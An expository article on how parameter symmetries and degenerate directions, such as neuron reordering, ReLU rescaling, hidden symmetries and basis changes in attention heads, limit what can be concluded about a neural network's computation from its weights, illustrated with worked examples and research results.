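# Parameter symmetries and degeneracy as limits on explaining a neural network from its weights

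## Weights, functions and what a weight-level explanation claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how the trained network produces its outputs, in terms a person can follow. The weights are an obvious place to look, since training changes nothing else, but many different weight settings compute exactly the same function. Some of this freedom comes from the architecture. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't affect the output. Some of it depends on the particular network and its data, because a trained network often contains weights that could change without affecting its outputs on any input it actually receives. A claim based on the weights may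 therefore describe an arbitrary choice among equivalent settings rather than the network's computation.

### One function, many weight settings

In the simplest networks, each layer takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, and adds a constant (the bias) to each sum. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. One such sum with its nonlinearity is a neuron, and a layer of neurons between the input and the output is a hidden layer. A common nonlinearity is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

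Two hidden neurons are enough to show the problem. Take the network

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x) + 1 ReLU(x − 1).

The first neuron has input weight 2 and output weight 3. The second has input weight 1, bias −1 and output weight 1. The output is zero for negative x, rises with slope 6 between 0 and 1, and rises with slope 7 above 1. Multiplying the first neuron's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 gives 0.3 ReLU(20x) + 1 ReLU(x − 1), which is the same function. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so the factor of 10 comes out of the ReLU and cancels the division.

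| | Original | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First neuron: input weight, output weight | 2, 3 | 20, 0.3 |
| First neuron: product of the two | 6 | 6 |
| Second neuron: input weight, output weight | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Neuron with the largest output weight | first | second |
| f(0.5) | 3 | 3 |
| f(2) | 13 | 13 |

Ranking the neurons by output weight gives opposite orders for two networks that no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell apart. Deleting a given neuron has the same effect in both networks. Without the first neuron, f(2) falls from 13 to 1, and without the second, it falls from 13 to 12.

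Let θ be the full list of a network's weights, including biases, and let f_θ be the function that the network computes with them. The parameter-to-function map takes θ to f_θ. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), calls it the realization map. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, by Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), defines a parameter symmetry as a transformation φ of the weights that leaves the function unchanged, so that f_φ(θ)(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x and every setting θ. Rescaling meets the "every setting" condition because it works on any ReLU neuron whatever its weights, so it is a property of the architecture and doesn't depend on the particular numbers 2 and 3.

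An orbit is the set of all weight settings that a given set of symmetries can reach from one starting setting. Rescaling only the first neuron gives a curve of settings, with input weight 2c and output weight 3/c for every positive c. Rescaling the second neuron and swapping the two neurons enlarge the orbit. An invariant is a quantity computed from the weights that has the same value everywhere on an orbit. The product of the first neuron's input and output weights, 6, is invariant under rescaling. Swapping the neurons moves that product to the second neuron, but both operations preserve the unordered pair of products, 6 and 1, along with the points at which their neurons switch on, x = 0 and x = 1 respectively.

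An orbit need not contain every setting that computes the function. If we add a third neuron with an output weight of zero, its input weight can take any value without changing the function, but positive rescaling cannot change that weight's sign.

A degenerate direction, a looser notion than a symmetry, is a direction in weight space along which the outputs on the given data do not change, exactly or to within a stated tolerance. If all the data lie between x = 0 and x = 1, for example, the second neuron never switches on, so raising its output weight from 1 to 100 changes no output on the data, although f(2) rises from 13 to 112. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) measure degeneracy by the squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's, averaged over a dataset. This average stays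 at zero along an exactly degenerate direction and below a threshold along an approximate one. They describe how to choose the threshold as an open problem. Continuous symmetries such as rescaling produce degenerate directions on every dataset, but a direction that is degenerate on one dataset need not come from a symmetry, as the change in f(2) shows.

### Three claims that someone might read from weights

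A weight-level explanation is an account of how a network computes its outputs that someone can read from its weights or check against them. The usual contrast, which *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) draws, is with activation-based work, which studies how a model responds to inputs. (Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network produces while it processes an input.)

"This neuron matters most because its outgoing weight is largest" is a weight-level explanation, and the example above shows that it is unsound. The product of the neuron's input and output weights would be a better measure of its importance.

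The claim "this head copies tokens" requires more background. The head belongs to a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called its residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It uses two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, to score how much the current token and each earlier one should contribute. It then averages those tokens' vectors, weighted by score, transforms the result with two more matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds it to the current token's residual stream.

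Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote this computation so that the four matrices appear only in two products, W_Q^T W_K and W_O W_V. They looked for copying in the second product. They multiplied it on one side by the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and on the other by the matrix that turns vectors into next-token scores. The result is a table of how much each token, once the head attends to it, raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. A copying head should make tokens raise their own scores. This tends to produce positive eigenvalues, which means that the table maps some combinations of tokens to positive multiples of themselves. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. Elhage and colleagues took that as strong evidence, though not proof, because a matrix can have only positive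 eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores. Parameter symmetry doesn't affect the result, because any change to W_O and W_V that preserves their product leaves the table unchanged. Any remaining doubt is about what counts as copying.

In the same kind of table, an entry's size can be a poor guide to its importance even when symmetries leave the entry unchanged. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer whose strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Rotating the residual stream cannot change this connection, because it is a product of matrices with the stream multiplied out. But its measured effect on the model's predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential connections from "IN". The note explains such large entries as by-products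 of fitting many connections into a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

The third claim, "these weights form a circuit", means that a set of weights together carries out some behaviour, such as closing a bracket or choosing a pronoun. Sets of weights are the usual unit because single weights rarely make sense alone. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for those places, and checked the rule on fresh text. In two transformers whose training had forced 98 to 99 per cent of the weights to zero, about 15 per cent of the remaining weights passed in one and about 10 per cent in the other. In an ordinary dense counterpart of one of them, 1.5 per cent passed, and in Pythia-70m,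 a small dense language model, 0.4 per cent passed. The test is demanding, and it covers when a weight matters but not what it does. Still, the results suggest that explaining an ordinary network weight by weight is unlikely to work.

### Why tie an explanation to the weights

Weight-level explanations are attractive because they can cover inputs that nobody has tested. If you test the two-neuron network only on inputs below 1, you see a slope of 6 and no sign of the second neuron, but you can work out from its weights that the slope is 7 at x = 1,000,000.

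Larger models offer the same advantage in principle. Elhage and colleagues found that a single head in a one-layer model has two separate factors, one for where to attend and one for what to predict. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". We can predict these specific mistakes from the form of the weights before seeing the model make them.

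Experiments on single inputs are harder to generalise from. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of an intervention on one input which shows that an internal signal for Polish surnames causes a later signal to switch on. The experiment does not show whether a signal for English surnames would do the same. To address this, the paper splits each connection into an input-invariant part and an input-dependent part.

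There are also engineering reasons to explain a network in terms of its own parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that when an explanation is stated in other terms, it is hard to edit the parameters with predictable results or to foresee how the network will behave on data unlike the data studied.

The best case for reading weights without data comes from an architecture that is easy to analyze. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced the usual nonlinearity with a product of two weighted sums, so a whole layer can be written as a table of pairwise interactions between inputs. They then took up a public challenge to discover the rule a network had learned for labeling images of handwritten digits. The rule was similarity to a secret target image. Earlier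 solvers had needed the dataset and a hint, but Pearce and colleagues recovered the target from the weights alone, as the one dominant eigenvector of the table. However, they used their own bilinear version of the network, and the method does not work on the original.

In ordinary language models, it is harder to get an explanation that holds for all inputs from the weights, because they give only the direct effect of one part on another, and the output also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares connections read from the weights with the circuit active on one prompt, "The team completed all". Two strong connections between internal features appeared in both. But for one of the features, the tokens with the strongest weight connections were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have no visible relation to what the feature does. An explanation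 for all inputs has to account for which connections are ever used, and the weights alone do not show this.

### Three questions about uniqueness

Talk of "the" explanation of a network tends to run together three separate questions.

A network's function does not determine its weights, as the two-neuron example shows. The weights may still be identifiable up to symmetry, meaning that any two weight settings that compute the same function are related by a known symmetry. This has been proved for some architectures.

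A network's weights do not determine a single explanation of what it does. Suppose we know that the weights are 2, 3, 1, −1 and 1. One account of the network says that two neurons switch on at 0 and at 1 and add slopes of 6 and 1. Another says that the network picks one of three straight lines according to where x falls. Both are correct, and no further fact about the weights decides between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states formally that an interpretation is relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and that at one extreme every circuit is a perfectly faithful but useless interpretation of itself. Elhage and colleagues encountered that extreme in practice. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of one head's effects on the next token has some 2.5 billion entries, and a second table of the same size governs which tokens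 the head attends to. Together they fully describe what a head in a one-layer model does, but they are far too large for anyone to hold in mind, and any shorter account involves choosing what to leave out.

The disagreement can also be about more than level of detail. In the experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several different algorithms matched its internal states under the standard causal tests. Whether this is a problem depends on what an explanation is for, and the paper mentions the pragmatic option of asking only that explanations allow prediction and control.

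Only experiments can show whether separately trained networks share an explanation, since two training runs need not arrive at the same function, let alone the same orbit. Symmetry makes the networks harder to compare. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually gives a poor network, but Lim and colleagues cite results in which the average performs as well as the originals once the neurons of one network are reordered to line up with the other's. Much of the apparent difference between such networks is in the order of their neurons.

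Pearce and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors of bilinear image models from different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The order of the hidden neurons does not matter in these models because the interaction table sums over them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy network twice from different random starting points. The connections that helped the network do its task agreed between the two runs, while those left over from crowding did not. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to place low confidence in it. If the pattern holds in larger models, two networks could share an explanation of the weights that help with the task and differ in the rest.

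## Reordering and rescaling neurons, and when nothing else is free

Swapping two neurons and rescaling a ReLU neuron preserve a network's function for the same reason. Write a hidden layer and the layer after it as W₂σ(W₁x + b), where W₁ and b hold the hidden neurons' input weights and biases, σ applies the nonlinearity to each neuron separately, and W₂ holds the output weights. Suppose an invertible matrix A satisfies σ(Az) = Aσ(z) for every vector z. (Mathematicians call σ equivariant under A.) Then

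W₂A⁻¹σ(AW₁x + Ab) = W₂A⁻¹Aσ(W₁x + b) = W₂σ(W₁x + b),

so the weights AW₁, Ab and W₂A⁻¹ compute the same function as W₁, b and W₂. Finding symmetries of this kind comes down to finding matrices that pass through the nonlinearity.

Permutation matrices, which reorder the entries of a vector, always commute with σ because σ applies the same function to every neuron. A layer of n neurons therefore has n! equivalent orderings. For 128 neurons, that is about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*), and in a deeper network the total is the product of the numbers for each layer. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, credits Hecht-Nielsen with the observation, in 1990, that network weights are redundant.

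Which other matrices work depends on the nonlinearity. For ReLU, A can be any diagonal matrix with positive entries, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for positive α. Each hidden neuron can therefore be scaled by its own factor. Scaling fails for tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, but A can flip the sign of any neuron because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Together with reordering, these flips give a layer of n tanh neurons 2ⁿ × n! equivalent settings. The sigmoid function, which runs from 0 to 1, satisfies sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), so flipping a sigmoid neuron also adds a constant, which the next layer's bias can absorb.

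Language models mostly use smoother nonlinearities, which allow less rescaling. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Scaling z changes that probability, so the scale does not factor out. Many recent models instead use gated SiLU layers, in which each neuron computes SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weights g form the gate branch and the weights u the linear branch. You can multiply u by any non-zero number, positive or negative, and divide the neuron's output weights by the same number without changing the neuron's contribution to the output. You cannot do this with g, because scaling g changes SiLU(g·x) by more than a constant factor. The sign of an output weight in such a layer can therefore be interpreted only together with the sign of the linear branch.

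| Nonlinearity | Reorder neurons | Rescale by a positive factor | Flip signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | yes | yes | no |
| tanh | yes | no | yes |
| Sigmoid | yes | no | with a change to the next bias |
| GELU | yes | no | no |
| Gated SiLU, linear branch | together with the gate | yes | yes |
| Gated SiLU, gate branch | together with the linear branch | no | no |

(Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small positive number and does not set them to zero.)

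Rescaling makes one dimension of weight space redundant for each hidden neuron. In a network with d inputs, one hidden layer and one output, each hidden neuron has d input weights, a bias and an output weight, so about one weight in d + 2 is redundant. Deng and colleagues put the share at about one in W + 1 for a deep network whose layers all have W neurons. The share is tiny in a wide network, but rescaling still changes the size of every weight into or out of a hidden neuron.

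The architecture can also restrict these freedoms. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image models, applies the same weights at every position in an image. Its neurons come in groups called channels, and only whole channels can move or change scale. A residual block adds its input to its output, so its output channels must keep the order and scale of its input channels. Only the channels inside the block are free. (Transformers add changes of basis in their attention heads and residual stream, which the next section covers.)

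### Rules that work for every network

Deng and colleagues prove that, for ReLU and leaky ReLU, reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors are the only sufficiently smooth changes that preserve the function of every network, even if changes can span several layers. Their result covers any map that takes each weight setting of a fixed architecture to another setting with the same function, provided the map is quasianalytic, meaning that it is smooth and that its Taylor series at any one point determines it everywhere. The reordering must be the same for all weight settings, but the factors may vary with the weights. The architecture can mix fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. Every hidden layer must have at least two neurons or channels, and the inputs must fill at least a small ball.

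The theorem depends heavily on its smoothness condition. For example, a rule could change a neuron's output weights only when the neuron never switches on, with the change shrinking to zero at the edge of the region where that holds. This rule preserves every network's function and can be smooth, but it isn't quasianalytic, because a quasianalytic map that changes nothing on an open region of weight space changes nothing anywhere. So the theorem excludes further quasianalytic rules that work for every network, but it leaves open whether a particular network has further equivalents, which anyone explaining one trained network needs to know.

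### Networks with neurons to spare

The easiest extra equivalents to find are in networks that are bigger than they need to be. A network is reducible if a narrower network of the same depth computes the same function, and irreducible otherwise. Take the network f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1) from the previous section and add neurons that it doesn't need:

- A neuron can be dead. We have already seen the case of a zero output weight. If a neuron never switches on, its output weight is free instead.
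- A neuron can duplicate another. With two copies of ReLU(2x), only the sum of their output weights matters, so the 3 can split into 1 and 2, or into 103 and −100.
- Two neurons can cancel. If they share their input weights and bias and have output weights of 5 and −5, they contribute nothing, whatever the shared weights are.
- A neuron can ignore its input. If its input weights are all zero, its output is constant and can move into the next bias.

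Someone who read the weight of −100 as strong suppression would be describing an arbitrary split.

Spare neurons also connect orderings that are otherwise separate. If neuron S has an output weight of zero, we can gradually change its input weights to match those of neuron A, then gradually shift A's output weight to S. A is now the spare. In the same way, A can replace neuron B, and B can then replace S. This swaps A and B without changing the function at any point. In an irreducible network with distinct neurons, no such path exists and the orderings are isolated from one another, apart from any rescaling.

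The function of a tanh network with one hidden layer fixes its weights up to reordering and sign flips, unless the network has superfluous neurons. Sussmann published this result in 1992 for irreducible networks, in which no neuron has an output weight of zero, none has only zero input weights, and no two have the same input weights and bias up to an overall sign. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites it as early work on whether a network's function determines its weights.

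Fefferman extended this to deep tanh networks in 1994. As Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) summarize his result in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, two tanh networks with the same function have the same architecture, including the number of layers, and the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. This holds under a few generic conditions, which almost all weight settings satisfy.

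### ReLU neurons that face the other way

ReLU networks have a further exception, which comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Consider a ramp that is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Two different networks compute it:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x).

In the network on the left, one neuron switches on when x is above 0 and the other when x is above 1. In the network on the right, one switches on when x is below 0 and the other when x is below 1. Each network needs both neurons, because the ramp has two folds and each ReLU neuron can make only one. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one network into the other. The statement "this neuron detects large x" is true in one network and false in the other, even though both give the same output for every input.

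Turning a neuron around leaves a linear term over, so this works only because the slopes of the leftover terms happen to cancel. Here the terms are x and −(x − 1), which add up to 1, and the output bias can supply that constant. If the second output weight were −0.9 instead of −1, a slope of 0.1 would be left over, and nothing in the network could supply it.

In *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, Ramakrishnan (2026) proves that, with one hidden layer, superfluous neurons and this identity are the only sources of equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling. The weight settings with no extra equivalents are also dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any setting. GELU and SiLU satisfy the same identity, so the two ramp networks stay equivalent if you replace ReLU with GELU in both, although they no longer compute an exact ramp.

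### Reading weights from folds

Deep ReLU networks are harder, and most results about them rest on geometry. Each neuron has a boundary, the set of inputs at which its weighted sum (bias included) is zero. The slope of the network's output generally changes there, because the neuron switches on or off. Boundaries of neurons in the first hidden layer are flat. Boundaries in later layers bend where they cross the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and researchers can infer the weights from these bends.

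Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y. An earlier neuron computes ReLU(x) and a later one computes ReLU(y + w ReLU(x) − 1). For negative x the earlier neuron is off, so the later neuron's boundary is the horizontal line y = 1. For positive x the boundary is the line y = 1 − wx. It therefore bends at x = 0, and we can recover w from the slope after the bend, which is −w.

Rolnick and Kording built an algorithm on this idea in 2020. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) gives the conditions under which the algorithm is supposed to recover a network up to reordering and rescaling. The boundaries must cross cleanly, with no more of them meeting at a point than you would expect by chance. Later layers must not hide any fold near the crossings. Every neuron's boundary must also cross the boundary of every neuron in the adjacent layers, because without a crossing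 there is no bend to measure.

These conditions are not quite enough. The change of slope across a fold is the same for ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), so folds alone cannot reveal on which side a neuron is active. Ramakrishnan gives a counterexample to the explicit version of the theorem that Grigsby and colleagues use. It has two inputs and three hidden neurons, with input weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and output weights of 1. The input weights add up to zero, so flipping the sign of z in all three neurons changes the output by at most a constant. The network meets the stated conditions but still has an equivalent that reordering and rescaling cannot produce. Ramakrishnan suggests that the conditions establish at best local identifiability, meaning uniqueness among nearby weight settings, and leaves even that as a conjecture.

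A second group of results shows that identifiable networks exist. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that if the layers never get wider from input to output, and the input and hidden layers all have width at least two, then some weight settings are unique among generic settings, up to reordering and rescaling. The networks being compared only need to agree on an open set of inputs. Grigsby and colleagues covered networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar have since removed both restrictions on how the widths may change. They prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of weight settings, and therefore a positive volume of them, that are unique in this sense among all settings, generic or not.

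However, an open set can be small. The title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to most architectures, not most weight settings. According to Deng and colleagues, it is still an open question whether almost every non-degenerate weight setting of a deep architecture is identifiable.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues come closer to a test for one network. They give a sufficient condition on two networks with the same architecture and a set Ω of inputs. If the condition holds and the networks agree everywhere on Ω, their weights are the same up to reordering and rescaling, so the networks also agree on all inputs outside Ω.

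### Hidden symmetries

Grigsby and colleagues call any remaining equivalence a hidden symmetry. They describe four ways in which it can arise in a deep ReLU network.

A neuron in a later layer can be dead for all inputs to the network. It receives the outputs of earlier ReLUs, which are never negative, so if its input weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs zero. If each weight and bias is independently positive or negative with equal probability, a neuron with five inputs has a 1 in 64 chance of being dead in this way.

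The weight between two neurons in adjacent layers can also be free if the neurons are never on together. Let a = ReLU(x) and c = ReLU(−x) be neurons in the first layer, and let ReLU(c + wa − 1) be a neuron in the second. As long as w is zero or negative, the second-layer neuron switches on only when x is below −1, where a is zero. So changing w from −1 to −100 has no effect on any input, even though neither neuron is dead or duplicated. It would be a mistake to read the −100 as a strong inhibitory connection.

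The other two mechanisms involve more of the network. In one, a later ReLU flattens several linear pieces made by earlier layers into one, erasing the effect of the weights that distinguished them. In the other, the earlier layers' outputs all lie in a flat subspace of the next layer's input space. The next layer's weights can then change in ways that tilt the boundaries where its neurons switch on, without changing what those neurons compute on the subspace.

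To estimate how common this is, Grigsby and colleagues measured functional dimension. For a finite set of inputs, they differentiate the network's outputs with respect to every weight and count the independent directions of change (the rank of the matrix of derivatives). The functional dimension is the largest count for any such set. It cannot exceed the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, because each neuron's scale is redundant. Our two-neuron network has seven weights, counting biases, and a functional dimension of five. The five are the two products and two switch-on points from the previous section, plus the output bias. If a network's functional dimension is below the maximum, some continuous change to its weights other than rescaling probably leaves its outputs unchanged.

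They drew 5,000 random weight settings for each architecture, using a standard initialization, with the number of inputs equal to the width of the hidden layers. The share that reached the maximum was:

| Layers of weights | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

At six layers, at least 95 per cent of the networks appeared to have hidden symmetries. Wider networks were less likely to have them only when the number of inputs grew with the width. With the inputs fixed at five, wider networks were slightly more likely to have them. Where the results clustered, the clusters were one width apart. A dead neuron would lower the result by twice the width, and a pair of neurons that are never on together would lower it by just one. Neither matches the spacing, so Grigsby and colleagues think that flattening by later layers or confinement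 to a subspace may be responsible.

I would not apply these percentages to trained networks of ordinary size, because the networks tested were tiny and untrained. The method also samples inputs, so it can underestimate functional dimension but not overestimate it, and it misses discrete equivalents such as neurons that face the other way. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) reports experiments on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. A quantity closely related to functional dimension stayed close to the number of parameters when inputs were chosen to make it as large as possible. On the training images it was lower and fell during training. This kind of freedom in the parameters depends on the data, and a later section discusses it.

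### Irreducible networks that are still not unique

Given Sussmann's theorem, you might hope to fix the problem by removing superfluous neurons. This does not work for deep ReLU networks. Let h be the output of a first-layer neuron, so that h is never negative. Then, for every h ≥ 0,

ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(3h + 2) = ReLU(1 − h) + ReLU(4h + 1).

The neuron with the fold at h = 1 has turned around, and the always-on neuron beside it has absorbed the leftover term h − 1. With one hidden layer, neurons could be turned around only if the leftover terms cancelled exactly. Here they don't have to cancel, and the same exchange still works if you change any of the weights slightly. Both neurons are needed, because a single ReLU is flat on one side of its fold and this function has a slope of 3 on one side and 4 on the other.

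Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out these exchanges in general for networks with two hidden layers. For what they call bottleneck networks, with generic weights, they describe every equivalent setting and give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two settings compute the same function. They also construct a network in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not, so checking a network layer by layer can miss a redundancy. Grillo and Montúfar prove that irreducible ReLU networks with continuous families of hidden equivalents fill open sets of weight space, so such networks are not isolated exceptions.

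Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that the boundary where a first-layer neuron switches on or off must appear in every generic equivalent of a generic network, provided that some second-layer neuron is on at some point along it. This holds for networks with two hidden layers and at least two neurons in the input and first hidden layers. An explanation is therefore safer if it refers to where such a neuron switches rather than to the side of the boundary on which it is on.

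So far the networks being compared have had the same architecture. For ReLU networks, unlike Fefferman's tanh networks, the function need not determine even the depth. The ramp from before has a third form, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), with two hidden layers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, characterize all such coincidences. They translate networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Two non-degenerate networks compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when a finite number of steps, each using one of the logic's axioms, turns one formula into the other. One of the axioms expresses the fact that

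y + ReLU(x − y) = x + ReLU(y − x),

where both sides equal the larger of x and y. The left side starts from y and adds any excess of x over y, and the right side does the reverse. These are two different procedures, and a person explaining the two networks from their weights would describe them differently.

### What an interpreter can take from this

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give interpretability as one of their motives for studying identifiability, since reading meaning into a layer's features makes more sense if the function allows only one set of weights, up to reordering and rescaling. This is the case for almost all tanh networks and almost all ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In those networks, a statement about the weights that stays true under the known symmetries is also a statement about the function. For example, if a hidden ReLU neuron switches on at x = 1, every equivalent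 network has a hidden neuron that does the same. A later section covers how to find such statements. For a deep ReLU network, you would first have to check that the particular network meets the conditions of a theorem. The theorems above cover tanh and ReLU-type neurons, so they don't settle the question for the GELU and gated SiLU layers of language models.

They also assume that a lot is known about the function. Most require two networks to agree on all inputs or on an open set of them, but a dataset has only finitely many points. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) derives conditions under which finitely many inputs are enough for a deep ReLU network, but only for local identifiability, so a distant weight setting could still produce the same outputs.

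The agreement also has to be exact. Compare two small tanh networks:

1,000 tanh(x + 0.001) − 1,000 tanh(x)

10,000 tanh(x + 0.0001) − 10,000 tanh(x)

Both networks are irreducible, so by Sussmann's theorem each is the only network of its size with its function, up to reordering and sign flips. But both closely approximate the slope of tanh, and their outputs differ by less than 0.0004 at every x even though their output weights differ by a factor of ten. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report a similar result for any architecture with at least three neurons in its first hidden layer and any nonlinearity in practical use. In each case, there is a sequence of networks whose functions shrink towards zero everywhere while the weights of every network computing them grow without limit.

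An interpreter already has the weights and doesn't need to recover them from the function, but the example still shows a limit on what you can learn from the weights. The output weight of 10,000 is a feature of the exact function, because no irreducible tanh network of that kind can compute the function with a different magnitude there. Yet a network without it behaves almost identically.

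## Changes of basis inside a transformer

The nonlinearity in an ordinary hidden layer prevents its neurons from being replaced with mixtures of one another without changing what the network computes. In a transformer, some weight matrices multiply each other with no nonlinearity in between, so applying the inverse to one matrix cancels any invertible mixing applied to the other. A single entry of one of these matrices is therefore even less meaningful on its own than a single weight of a ReLU neuron.

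### The free bases inside an attention head

Suppose an attention head compares the token at position i with an earlier token at position j. It multiplies their residual-stream vectors x_i and x_j by W_Q and W_K to get a query and a key. Up to a constant factor, the attention score is the dot product of the two:

(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j.

Take any invertible matrix Λ. Replace W_Q with ΛW_Q, and replace W_K with Λ^(−T) W_K, where Λ^(−T) is the inverse of the transpose of Λ. The product of the two matrices becomes

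W_Q^T Λ^T Λ^(−T) W_K = W_Q^T W_K,

so every score stays the same.

For example, suppose the query is (1, 2) and two earlier tokens have the keys (3, 1) and (1, 3). The scores are 5 and 7. If Λ multiplies the query's first coordinate by 10, the keys' first coordinates are divided by 10. The query becomes (10, 2), the keys become (0.3, 1) and (0.1, 3), and the scores are still 5 and 7. But the keys now point in almost the same direction, with the cosine of the angle between them up from 0.6 to 0.97.

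The other two matrices have the same freedom. Averaging is linear, so any invertible matrix M passes through the head's weighted average, in which token j has the attention weight a_j:

W_O M⁻¹ Σ a_j M W_V x_j = W_O Σ a_j W_V x_j.

Only the products W_Q^T W_K and W_O W_V therefore affect what the head does, so a later section uses them as invariants. In GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, queries, keys and values have 64 dimensions. Λ and M each have 64² = 4,096 free entries, so 8,192 of the 196,608 weights in a head's four matrices are redundant, or about 4 per cent. The same redundancy occurs wherever two weight matrices multiply directly. Zhao and colleagues list LoRA as an example, a fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix.

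Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that inserting Λ has no effect on the residual stream but can change the query and key vectors almost arbitrarily. They also prove that no fixed dot product between keys can be a property of the network's function. For example, Λ can multiply every key by a constant c, which multiplies the dot product of any two keys by c².

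The heads in a layer can also be reordered without changing the layer's output, because the layer adds their outputs together. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so each layer has 12! (479,001,600) equivalent orderings.

For a single attention layer, these are usually the only weight changes that preserve its function. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 theorem about two attention layers that compute the same function. Such layers must have the same number of heads, and you can turn one into the other by reordering its heads and applying a suitable Λ and M to each. The theorem requires all four matrices of every head to have full rank, since otherwise a head would have dimensions that it doesn't use. It also requires every head in a layer to have a different query-key product. Two heads with the same product would attend to the same tokens,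 so you could divide the sum of their value-output products between them in any way, as with duplicate neurons. Almost all weight settings meet both conditions.

Tran and colleagues also tested how much these arbitrary bases matter when comparing trained networks. In six-layer image and text models with four heads per layer, they retrained only the first attention layer, several times from different random starts. The loss generally rises along the straight line between two of the resulting sets of weights. When they reordered the heads to match, between 41 and 96 per cent of this rise remained, depending on the dataset and the measure. When they also matched the bases inside each head, only 7 to 12 per cent remained. Most of the apparent difference between the retrained layers therefore came from the choice of basis. This result didn't extend to whole models on large datasets such as ImageNet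 and WikiText-103, where the rise persisted whatever head orderings they tried.

### How rotary position embeddings narrow the choice

Attention needs information about each token's position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, which leaves the freedom to change basis inside the heads intact. Llama, Qwen and many other recent models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair.

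Let R_n be the rotation for position n. A query at position m and a key at position n now have the score

x_m^T W_Q^T R_(n−m) W_K x_n.

There is now a matrix between W_Q and W_K, so Λ^T has to pass through R_(n−m) before it can meet its inverse. It can do so only if it commutes with the rotations for every distance between tokens. This imposes two restrictions. Pairs that turn at different speeds can't mix. Within one pair, the only matrices that commute with the rotations have the form

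[ a  −b ]
[ b   a ]

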